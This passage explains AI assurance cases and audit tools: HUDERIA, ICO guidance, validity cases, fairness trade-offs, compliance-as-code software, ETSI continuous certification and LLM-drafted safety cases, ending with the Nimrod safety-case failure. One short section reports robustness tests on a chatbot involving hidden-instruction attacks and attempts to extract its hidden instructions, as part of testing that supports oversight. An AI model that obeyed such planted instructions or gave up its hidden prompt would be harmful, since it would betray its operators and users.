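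### The assurance case proposed to the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked the Alan Turing Institute for a way to assess AI systems. The institute responded with *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, September 2021), which combines a risk questionnaire, consultation with affected people, an impact assessment and an assurance case.

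The top-level goals of the assurance case are safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and good and lawful handling of data. Each goal has claims below it about properties of the system or the project. Fairness, for example, requires claims about bias mitigation, non-discrimination, equality, and diversity and inclusiveness.

The earlier steps supply the content. Answers to the questionnaire automatically generate a report that shows the team which rights are at stake and which goals and properties to concentrate on. In the consultation and impact assessment, the team looks for further harms, judges their severity and plans how to address them. At the benefits office, applicants might explain that the tool misreads foreign birth certificates. The office would then add and test the claim that the tool reads foreign certificates as accurately as domestic ones. Finally, the team has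 to ask whether its property claims are together sufficient for the goal.

Some of the sample claims can be used as template entries as written, such as the claim that a team member monitors use of the system and may revoke it if the system proves harmful. Others only record that an activity took place. "An equality impact assessment was performed" would be true even if the assessment had found serious discrimination. Another claim is that independent experts analysed the data to determine "acceptable levels of bias", but it includes no level and no reason why the experts should decide what others have to accept.

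Leslie and colleagues warn against weak evidence. In their example, a developer claims that a group of stakeholders approved a design, but it had sent them letters, given them a week to object and counted silence as approval.

### What the Council adopted

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, keeps the risk analysis, the consultation and the impact assessment, and its fourth element is a mitigation plan. It contains no assurance case. Users identify possible harms and plan a response to each, but nobody has to argue that the responses are enough.

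The current edition, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), is still useful to an auditor. Users first consider whether AI suits the problem at all, then judge how serious, lasting, reversible and probable each possible harm is and how many people it affects. But the guidance isn't binding, consultation is optional, and users choose their own thresholds and triggers for later reviews. That flexibility is understandable in a text for dozens of countries with different laws, but it makes HUDERIA a method for finding risks rather than an audit blueprint.

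An auditor could restore much of what the Council left out by turning each row of the mitigation plan into a claim. If a row lists late payments as a serious problem and limiting the delay as the office's planned response, the claim is that every applicant with a flagged application gets a review or a payment within ten working days.

### The British guidance and its uncertain status

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), still includes the assurance case in its guidance. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, helps organisations explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected. Its *Annexe 5* describes how a developer can build an assurance case for a goal such as fairness. The developer can then give an applicant a plain summary and show auditors the confidential evidence.

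The ICO's sample fairness claim is that "target variables or their measurable proxies do not reflect underlying structural biases or discrimination". The target variable is what the model learns to predict, here the errors that caseworkers recorded in past applications. The claim would be very hard to prove, and records of what the developers did to avoid bias would not prove it. A more useful part of the annexe is the "justification" that authors can attach to a claim, which explains why they chose the claim and how it serves the goal.

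The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May. Since 12 May it has also been required to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expected final guidance that summer and the code in 2027. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the AI and automated-decision guidance as forthcoming.

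Assurance cases could be useful for the code. Arnold & Porter report that, under the draft guidance, human involvement counts as meaningful only if someone actively reviews a decision before it takes effect. The benefits office could turn this into a testable claim by planting wrong flags among real ones and counting how many of the planted flags its caseworkers overturn.

### The validity case

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) address a different problem, which is that an institution may predict something accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about a person. In their example, a model predicts which employees will leave within a year, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Accurate predictions don't show that the model measures diligence, or that rejecting applicants with low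 scores improves recruitment. The predictions may also be inaccurate for applicants, because the employer tested the model only on people it had hired.

They therefore propose a "validity case" for each claim that an institution uses to justify a decision. The institution has to show that the output means what it says it means, that the evidence supports the conclusion, and that the conclusion applies to the people and setting in question. Seven questions organise the case. The right-hand column applies them to the flagging tool:

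| Question | What the benefits office would have to provide |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | A definition of the errors that a flag predicts, and of the flag's role in withholding payment |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | An account of who checked past applications, and whose errors nobody looked for |
| What could undermine the inference? | Tests of other explanations, such as a badly translated form |
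| Why does the evidence apply here? | Results for this office's applicants and caseworkers as well as the supplier's test data |
| What reliance is justified? | A comparison of errors caught with delays caused, and with alternatives such as a phone call |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named supplier, official and assessor, and a reviewer who can disregard the flag and correct the decision |
| When must reliance change? | The failures, complaints and changes that require renewed validation, and the name of whoever can suspend the tool |

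Suppose past caseworkers recorded errors in 10% of applications from people born in the country and 20% of applications from people born abroad. Applicants born abroad may make mistakes twice as often. Or both groups may make mistakes in 25% of applications, and caseworkers checked 40% of applications from people born in the country and 80% of those from people born abroad (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20). Both explanations fit the records. Checking a random sample of applications from each group would distinguish them, but adding more records of the same kind would not, however many there were.

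Renewed validation is due after changes such as a new model, a new population or a new workflow. Mukundan and colleagues also tell assessors what to do with the result:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution must get better evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim.
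- If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the institution must suspend the affected use, investigate, and reconsider past decisions.

The duty to reopen past decisions is a valuable addition to an audit template because fixing the flagging tool helps future applicants but does nothing for someone who has already lost a home. Mukundan and colleagues also forbid using strengths elsewhere to average out a serious weakness, and want independent assessors where the consequences are severe or the assumptions are contested.

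Nobody has yet shown that the method works. Mukundan and colleagues say that a completed template alone provides no assurance and that researchers should test whether assessors reach consistent conclusions and whether affected people get effective remedies. The power to suspend a system must also come from a law, a contract or the institution's own rules.

### Where evidence ends

The benefits office claims that its tool treats applicants born abroad as fairly as everyone else. To test this, auditors check 1,000 random applications from each group, and the difference in mistakes turns out to be real:

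| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that the tool flags | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Sound applications that it flags | 90 of 900 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All flagged applications | 170 (17%) | 240 (24%) |
| Flagged applications that contain an error | 80 of 170 (47%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |

Applicants who made no mistake run the same 10% risk of a delay whether they were born in the country or abroad, so the tool is fair by that measure. But applicants born abroad are more likely to face a check, which makes the tool unfair to them by a second measure. A flag on someone born in the country is more likely to be baseless, so by a third measure the tool is unfair to applicants born in the country.

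More data would not remove the conflict. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan about risk scores. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a score generally can't mean the same thing in both groups and also have the same average in both among people with the same outcome. Perfect prediction is one of the few exceptions. The office should probably choose the rate of wrong flags, because a delay does most harm to people who made no mistake. That choice depends on a judgement about which harm matters most, which the auditors can't settle from their figures.

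The office also has to decide whom to compare. Suppose that of the 800 sound applications from people born abroad, 320 are from women and 480 are from men, and the tool flags 51 of the women's and 29 of the men's. That is 16% for women and 6% for men, although the rate for all applicants born abroad is 10%, the same as for everyone else. Discrimination law narrows the choice by protecting certain characteristics, but it doesn't list every combination an auditor should examine. The office could also compare the tool with its caseworkers, who might have picked out even more sound applications for checking.

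Finally, someone has to set the largest gap that the office will tolerate. Suppose this is two percentage points. The measured gap is zero, but with samples of this size the 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to +2.9 points, which is too wide to support the claim. With the same rates, the office would need about 1,730 sound applications from each group. Statistical analysis can't determine whether a two-point gap is acceptable. If 50,000 people born abroad submit sound applications each year, that gap means 1,000 more of them wait for money they are owed.

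### Does a template bury these choices?

One objection is that a template makes political choices look like engineering decisions. Once a form contains the line "maximum gap: two points", other offices will copy it. Auditors will check that the measured gap is within the limit, and nobody will ask who chose the limit or why. The phrase "acceptable levels of bias" in the Turing Institute's proposal shows how easily this can happen.

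Defenders of templates can reply that somebody makes these choices anyway. Without a written claim, the tolerated gap may exist only in a supplier's settings, where applicants can't find it. With an assurance case, applicants can see that the office chose to equalise wrong flags instead of all flags, and can argue against that choice.

The reply is convincing only if the template requires reasons. It should leave the measure, comparison groups and gap blank, and require the office to record who chose them, which alternatives they rejected and who bears the resulting burdens. Mukundan and colleagues similarly want institutions to justify their fairness criteria and the burdens that result. The office's choices should also have an expiry date so that a new head of casework can't simply inherit them.

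### Who should be heard

Council of Europe guidance suggests including people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little influence over the system. For the flagging tool, that means applicants whose payments were late, including some who gave up. Waiting for complaints would miss many of them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

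The office should consult them before it sets the measure and the gap, and record each objection as a defeater that the case must address. The supplier should also attend. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised developers' freedom to pass liability for their systems to the organisations that use them, which are often less able to prevent harm. An official who answers to the public should then make the final choice, because neither the assessor nor the supplier has a mandate to decide how much unfairness applicants must tolerate.

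### The fundamental rights impact assessment as evidence

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Each of these deployers must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

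This assessment would be good evidence that the benefits office has identified the affected groups and planned a response, especially if the office used HUDERIA's questions and consulted applicants. It would be poor evidence that the tool is fair, because the office is assessing its own plans before it has used the tool. Each risk in the assessment should therefore lead to a claim with a test. If the office lists delays for applicants born abroad, the template should require the rate of wrong flags for that group, updated whenever the supplier changes the model.

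The Act requires deployers to update the assessment when its contents change or go out of date. An auditor can make that duty easier to enforce by linking the assessment to the assurance case. For example, if the office starts using the tool for housing grants, the assessment no longer describes the tool's use accurately. The office should then also have to reopen the fairness claim, since people who apply for housing grants may make different mistakes.

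## Software that produces and checks compliance evidence

Whenever the supplier changed the model, the benefits office would have to recalculate its rate of wrong flags, record the result, compare it with the limit and file it under the right legal duty. Software can do much of this work. Developers have designed programs and procedures that test a model during training, raise an alarm when a running system changes, keep a certificate current, or write and review assurance cases. So far, these programs and procedures are better at confirming that evidence exists and is recent than at assessing whether it supports the claim.

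### Requirements that a computer can run

Cloud companies that want to sell to the American government have to show that they meet long lists of security controls. OSCAL, a format from the US standards institute NIST, lets them write the controls, the plan for checking them and the results as files that other programs can read. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, extend the format to AI by adding 16 properties to the description of a control:

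| What the properties record | Properties |
|---|---|
| The test | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, method (automated or manual), and target (system, dataset or model) |
| Timing | Phase of the system's life, and how often or over what period to measure |
| Consequence | Severity, and whether a failure leads to a log entry, a warning or a halt |
| Origin | The risk, treatment, policy and objective behind the control |
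| Justification | Reason for the threshold, criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and record of any consultation |

The last row brings the format closest to an assurance case. The AI Act doesn't define how much residual risk is acceptable, and a provider that fills in these fields must at least name the source of its limit.

The software has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the controls into a file stored alongside the model's code. In the evidence layer, seven probes run while the model trains and record details such as software versions, hardware and digital fingerprints of the data. The enforcement layer calculates each metric and compares it with its threshold. When a control fails, the software records a risk and an open task and, in the strictest mode, stops training.

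The first trial was a credit-scoring model, trained on a public German dataset of 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones:

| When | Control | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Balance between bad and good risks | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between the sexes' outcomes | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between age groups' outcomes | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
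| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Difference between the sexes' outcomes | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

To reduce the difference between women and men, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues gave each borrower a weight in training:

weight = share of the group × share of the outcome / share with both

Women make up 31% of the dataset, bad risks 30%, and women who are bad risks 10.9%. Each woman who is a bad risk therefore gets a weight of 0.31 × 0.30 / 0.109 ≈ 0.85, and each woman who is a good risk gets about 1.08. The weighted share of bad risks is then 30% for both sexes.

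Each pass in the table means that a calculated number fell on the right side of a limit, but the limit may be a poor one. A model that rated everybody a good risk would be right 70% of the time and treat women and men identically. It would meet the accuracy limit and score perfectly on the last control, yet be useless to a bank. Neither control after training covers age, although age failed a check before training. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave that problem to a later cycle, before the system goes on sale.

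The gender control before training has more serious problems. The results table gives a ratio of 0.818, but the text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Since 30% of the borrowers are bad risks, those rates can only be the shares of each gender who are bad risks. But the policy file justifies its limit with an American rule that compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome and requires the lower rate to be at least four-fifths of the higher. Those rates are 64.8% for women and 72.3% for men, a ratio of 0.90. The rule also comes from guidelines on hiring, not lending. The software checks its output files against NIST's format, and a file containing any of the three ratios would pass.

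The second trial used a ready-made model that marks 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. The software checked measures such as sensitivity by age and gender and produced 37 rows of results, but the paper reports none of the values. The trial shows that the software runs on a second kind of model, but not how well that model reads scans. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also place the model under point 5(a) of the Act's Annex III, which covers public benefits. Medical devices belong under Annex I and often need an outside assessor, so a provider that copied this classification could prepare its records for the wrong procedure.

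The lead author founded the company that maintains the software. The code is open, so others can repeat the trials.

### Following an alarm through a chatbot

The OSCAL software covers the period before a system goes on sale. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, also cover systems in use. Where the catalogue of checks described earlier leaves the work to an assessor, they turned the Act's requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically:

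| Articles | Subject | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | 8 | Is the document collection the same as at the last assessment? |
| 10, 11 and 53 | Origin of data | 7 | Has the maker of the underlying model published a summary of its training data? |
| 10 and 13 | Bias and transparency | 5 | Do answers stay the same when only the user's apparent background changes? |
| 12 | Logs | 7 | Can people detect tampering with the logs? |
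| 14 | Human oversight | 7 | Do staff review enough answers? |
| 15 | Robustness | 9 | Does the system resist enough attacks? |

One of the two systems in their trial was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answers 12,000 questions a day by searching 84,000 documents. The company kept rebuilding this collection without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the rate of invented information in answers to 500 fixed test questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, so it is unclear whether the Act would have required a new assessment.

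The software caught the first rebuild. The alarm starts with a comparison, and what follows depends on its grade:

1. The software calculates a fingerprint of the document collection and compares it with the fingerprint from the last assessment. They differ, so the check fails.
2. For a first-grade alarm, the software repeats the robustness tests within 4 hours.
3. For a second-grade alarm, a person also reviews the risks within 48 hours.
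4. For a third-grade alarm, the company repeats the full conformity assessment. This grade is for newly discovered abilities, which the system looks for every month.

Paul and Nandy don't say whether a changed collection raises a first-grade or a second-grade alarm. The robustness tests consist of attacks, such as hidden instructions and attempts to get prohibited advice, so after a first-grade alarm a chatbot could pass them and still invent twice as much as before. A second-grade alarm would bring in a person, but weekly rebuilds would then require 52 reviews a year. It would be better to add the 500 questions to the automatic tests and call in a person when the error rate rises.

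The company should also keep the old collection in use until the tests finish. If users ask questions like the 500, an increase of 3.9 percentage points would produce about 78 extra faulty answers in 4 hours and 936 in 48 hours.

A fingerprint can also trigger false alarms, because even correcting a comma changes it. If the law changes and nobody updates the documents, the answers become wrong but the fingerprint stays the same, so no alarm is raised. Paul and Nandy do not report a count of false alarms.

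### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Paul and Nandy calculate the share of attacks that a system must resist:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest decline it will accept. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. With a baseline of 97%, a tolerance of two points and a floor of 90%, the threshold is 95%. The chatbot would fail, because 23% of attempts to extract its hidden instructions and 8% of attempts to get prohibited advice succeeded. Paul and Nandy report that it also failed its real threshold, but they don't publish that threshold.

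The software records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. This is an improvement on a number hidden in code. But a provider that claims less in its documentation gets a lower threshold, which leaves only the floor to protect users.

The bias check is easier to pass by accident. The software repeats a question with different hints about the user's age, income, region or gender, and measures eight features of the answers, such as how cautious they are. The system passes if no feature differs by a statistically significant amount. The chatbot failed on three features with 500 questions, but it might have passed with 20 because the test would have been too small to detect the differences. As with the benefits office's fairness claim, the provider should have to show that any difference is below a stated limit.

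Even the check on human oversight depends on an interpretation. Staff reviewed 50 answers a day, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. That could mean finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, for which 59 reviews a day would be enough, or measuring the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, which might take about 375.

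Paul and Nandy compared their results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers, who took 72 hours to find eight problems in the chatbot. The software-based audit found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing failed checks. In the other system, which writes marketing copy, both methods found the same four problems. Agreement on all 12 problems is encouraging, but software that caught only 78% of such problems would still find all 12 about one time in twenty. The paper doesn't make clear whether the developers had finished writing the checks before they saw the auditors' findings, and the comparison can't reveal problems that both methods missed.

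### A certificate that can update itself

An alarm is of limited use unless somebody can withdraw an approval because of it. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from one of Europe's three official standards bodies, assigns that power. The method, known as CABCA, replaces occasional audits with a repeating cycle. One of the specification's examples is a program that forecasts demand for an online shop:

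| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | The organisation selects the laws and standards that apply | Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act |
| A1 | It turns them into risks, metrics, limits and measurements | A daily "population stability index" of at most 0.20 |
| A2 | Software collects evidence and measures | The index is 0.27 |
| A3 | Software compares the results with the limits | The index has been too high for three days in a row |
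| A4 | Software reports and updates the status | "Non-conformant (temporary)" |
| A5 | The organisation corrects the fault, and the next cycle checks the correction | A plan to retrain on recent data within eight days |

The index measures how far incoming data have moved from the training data. For each category, the software subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of new share over old. It then adds up the results. Suppose half the orders in the training data were for less than €20, and now three quarters are:

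0.25 × ln(0.75 / 0.50) + (−0.25) × ln(0.25 / 0.50) ≈ 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27

The shop should monitor its forecast errors as well as the index, since it learns its actual sales within a week. The index could stay below 0.20 even if the forecasts were far too high, for example if a competitor took half the shop's customers but the mix of orders stayed the same.

A new cycle begins on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as drift or a security anomaly. ETSI defines three roles. The auditee, usually the provider, chooses the requirements and metrics and runs the measurements. The auditing party assesses the results, and an attesting entity announces whether the system conforms. The assessment route determines who fills the last two roles:

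| Route | Auditing party | Attesting entity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider |
| Third-party assessment | An independent body with access to the provider's reports and evidence | Usually the same body |
| Certification | An accredited certification body, which audits the reports from either of the other routes | The certification body, which issues or revokes the certificate |

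Certification could provide a strong means of review. The certification body's software could read the provider's results continuously and revoke the certificate if the results deteriorate. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. In a self-assessment, which the AI Act allows for most Annex III systems, the provider does both jobs. ETSI relies partly on objective measurements to keep such assessments impartial, but the provider also chooses what to measure.

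CABCA also allows a provider's software to query a supplier's conformity status automatically. The benefits office could learn within minutes that its summariser had failed a test. But if the supplier had assessed itself, the office would only be getting the supplier's own opinion sooner.

ETSI requires a justification for every pass-or-fail threshold, based on the system's intended use, and a description of the uncertainty in each measurement. Its other example, an assistant for customer support, shows that a system can meet a justified threshold and still violate the underlying requirement. No readable personal data may appear in the assistant's answers or logs. The limit is 0.5% rather than zero because scanning software sometimes mistakes harmless text for personal data. The scanner flags 0.3%, and the report lists the assistant as "conformant". Yet every flagged text could be a real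 leak. If they all were, and the scanner caught only half of all leaks, the true rate would be 0.6%, above the limit. To estimate the true rate, somebody would have to read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged texts.

ETSI (2026) announced the specification in January, promising a framework for detecting non-conformities in real time. However, the specification's two examples are invented, and it reports no trial. It is also not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

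### Language models that draft assurance cases

Even with metrics and alarms, people still have to write the argument, and researchers have tried to automate that too. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, worked with Catalink, a small company that makes a wildfire monitor. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, Catalink is allowed to assess its own monitor, but it has to find the evidence in scattered design documents, test reports and internal records.

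An agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B took a requirement, searched Catalink's documents repeatedly and arranged what it found into claims, arguments and evidence. It ran locally, so no confidential documents went to an outside company. It produced 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence in them, 307 (86%) referred to a source. The other 49 could help Catalink find gaps in its documentation. But only 22 of the 42 distinct sources had a file extension, so an auditor might struggle to find some of the others.

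Ikhwantri and colleagues say that this percentage measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. To check the reasoning, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether one statement supports another. It was right on 21 of 24 pairs of statements (88%) from an independent auditor's records. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

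In BERT's training data, the examples of failed support paired a statement with an unrelated claim, such as a battery test with a claim about passwords. BERT would not have learned from these examples to recognise evidence that is on topic but too weak, which is harder to spot.

The product's owner, a co-author of the study, also examined 60 decisions by BERT and another model, each with the words that had influenced it highlighted. For the version of BERT that had scored 88%, the explanations averaged 3.06 out of 5. The owner considered only 42% of this version's decisions technically correct, but could also answer "unsure".

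### Language models that review them

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave models the auditor's job. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four assurance cases that people had written, including one for a pain-relief pump. The models applied each of the four stages in SCSC's review guidance, from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it. With three styles of instruction and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. One researcher rated them all for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages were:

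| Model | Brief instructions | Step-by-step instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |

The models were most useful for finding structural faults, but even there they missed some duplicate labels and unsupported claims. They sometimes referred to parts of a case that did not exist. They also flagged the absence of documents that nobody had given them. When the instructions were brief, their advice was often too general to use.

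The pump's safety case gives two different claims the same label, G3, a small fault that can mislead a model. The claim that the pump's makers have dealt with overinfusion has no support, but the claim about underinfusion is supported. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overinfusion claim lacked evidence, while Gemini reported that both claims lacked it.

The models also graded the assurance cases. Their average grades were similar, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance, between −0.16 and 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer whose case got a bad grade could therefore try another model to get a better grade.

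Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The models they tested date from May 2024 to May 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to what a model could do now. The experiment's main weakness would remain even with a newer model. Nobody had a full list of the faults in the four cases, so the ratings can't show what share of them the models missed. Researchers could plant faults in sound cases, for instance by deleting an assumption the argument depends on, and count how many a current model finds.

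### Current evidence, faulty argument

Most of this software would have passed the benefits office's first argument. Its two test reports were recent, both results were within their limits, and a drafting agent could have cited both. The argument's fault was assuming that the two kinds of failure were unrelated. No metric measured that assumption, so no alarm could have gone off. A good language model might have noticed the problem, but only if someone had given it the argument as well as the test results.

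The developers have replies to this objection. Paul and Nandy warn that passing the checks can create misplaced confidence and does not replace legal judgement. Their remedy is to record every threshold and every substitute measure so that people can challenge them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues link each control to the risk it addresses and provide a field for justifying its threshold. Ikhwantri and colleagues leave the final decision on compliance to experts. All of them can also argue that automation gives experts more time to think.

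These replies are reasonable, but they depend on somebody reading the records. In the chatbot audit, people spent their 14 hours on checks that had failed. With that approach, nobody would review a bad argument whose checks all passed. Reviewers should therefore also examine some passed checks, starting with those the top claim depends on most.

The software could help by storing the argument next to the measurements. Safety performance indicators already tie a measurement to a claim. Each step of reasoning could have a similar entry listing its assumptions, who accepted it and an expiry date. The software would then show a claim as supported only if the tests had passed and someone had accepted the reasoning. At the benefits office, the top claim would have stayed unsupported until someone tested whether caseworkers notice a missing fact.

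## The Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. After a two-year investigation for the government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that proper care in preparing the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

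### How fuel reached a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since 1969. The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints, traces the fire to three design decisions. Around 1969, Hawker Siddeley installed a "cross-feed" duct to carry hot air between the engines. Around 1979, British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to the duct, and around 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

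During refuelling, surplus fuel could escape through a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through joints and seals. Haddon-Cave considered this the most likely source of the fuel that collected beside the duct, in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, and a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely. Fighting in the area cut short the search of the crash site, so the source of the fuel is uncertain, but he had no doubt that the duct system ignited it.

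Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew received two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling. They couldn't reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic system to put it out. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode.

It is quite possible that no part of the aircraft broke. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, if the fuel came from the overflow, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. An engineer who checked each separately could therefore have found nothing wrong. The danger came from their positions, and from a 1989 design change that added a source of fuel to an aircraft that already had a hot pipe running through it.

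### Hazard H73

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

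BAE Systems did list a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct, as Hazard H73. What happened next is the most instructive part of the story:

1. BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly. It left the hazard "open", meaning that work remained, and "unclassified", meaning that nobody had settled how serious the risk was.
2. At the handover meetings in 2004, 40% of all the hazards were open and 30% were unclassified. The two groups overlap, since H73 was in both. BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were in this state.
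3. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The project team, which had not read them carefully either, classified the remaining hazards itself. It rated H73 "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

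### False evidence

The safety case did contain reasons for thinking that a fire was unlikely or controllable. The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares several of them with the real aircraft:

| What the safety case said | What was true |
|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system would deal with a fire in this part of the aircraft | There was no such system there |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, for the air conditioning |
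| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Arithmetic alone refutes the last row. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year and the claimed rate applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have one leak in a century. Even if the rate applied to each coupling, and every aircraft had, say, 300 of them, the fleet would have three leaks a year, a tenth of the number in 1988.

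The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss could have corrected all of this. They had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

The safety case left out the overflow valve just in front of the compartment, although crews had already seen fuel come out of it during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further aft.

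### Warnings that reopened nothing

In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished, so the project team could easily have reconsidered H73. The review says the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

The leaks were a slower warning. People had grown used to them over decades because no disaster had followed, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Nobody tracked the trend in leaks or analysed past duct failures, according to the chapter of the review posted online by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association. Delays to the Nimrod's replacement also kept old aircraft flying past their planned retirement. XV230 would probably have been scrapped before September 2006 if the replacement had arrived on time.

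A monitoring trigger set at nine leaks a year could have dealt with the leaks. On the generous reading above, with three expected leaks a year, nine or more would occur by chance in less than 1% of years. At one leak a fortnight, the fleet would have reached nine in 18 weeks. The project team would then have had to withdraw the claim that leaks were improbable, and H73 could no longer have relied on it.

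A single duct rupture should be enough to reopen every claim that assumes the duct is sound. Postponing the aircraft's retirement should also reopen claims, since evidence about a 30-year-old aircraft doesn't automatically apply to the same aircraft at 37.

### Reviewers who lacked independence or did not read

According to Yu and colleagues, the developer normally prepares and reviews a safety case, and a separate authority then decides whether to accept it. On the Nimrod, these roles overlapped. BAE Systems judged designs that it and its predecessor companies had produced, and the project team wrote the last phase of the safety case, which it was also supposed to accept as the customer.

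QinetiQ was a separate company, so it nominally provided an outside check on the safety case. The review found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the crucial meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. The project team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. If an audit template had required only the name of an independent reviewer, entering "QinetiQ" would have met the requirement.

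The British inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which reported in 2001, had heard a similar complaint. A former railway inspector told it that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Leveson's objection

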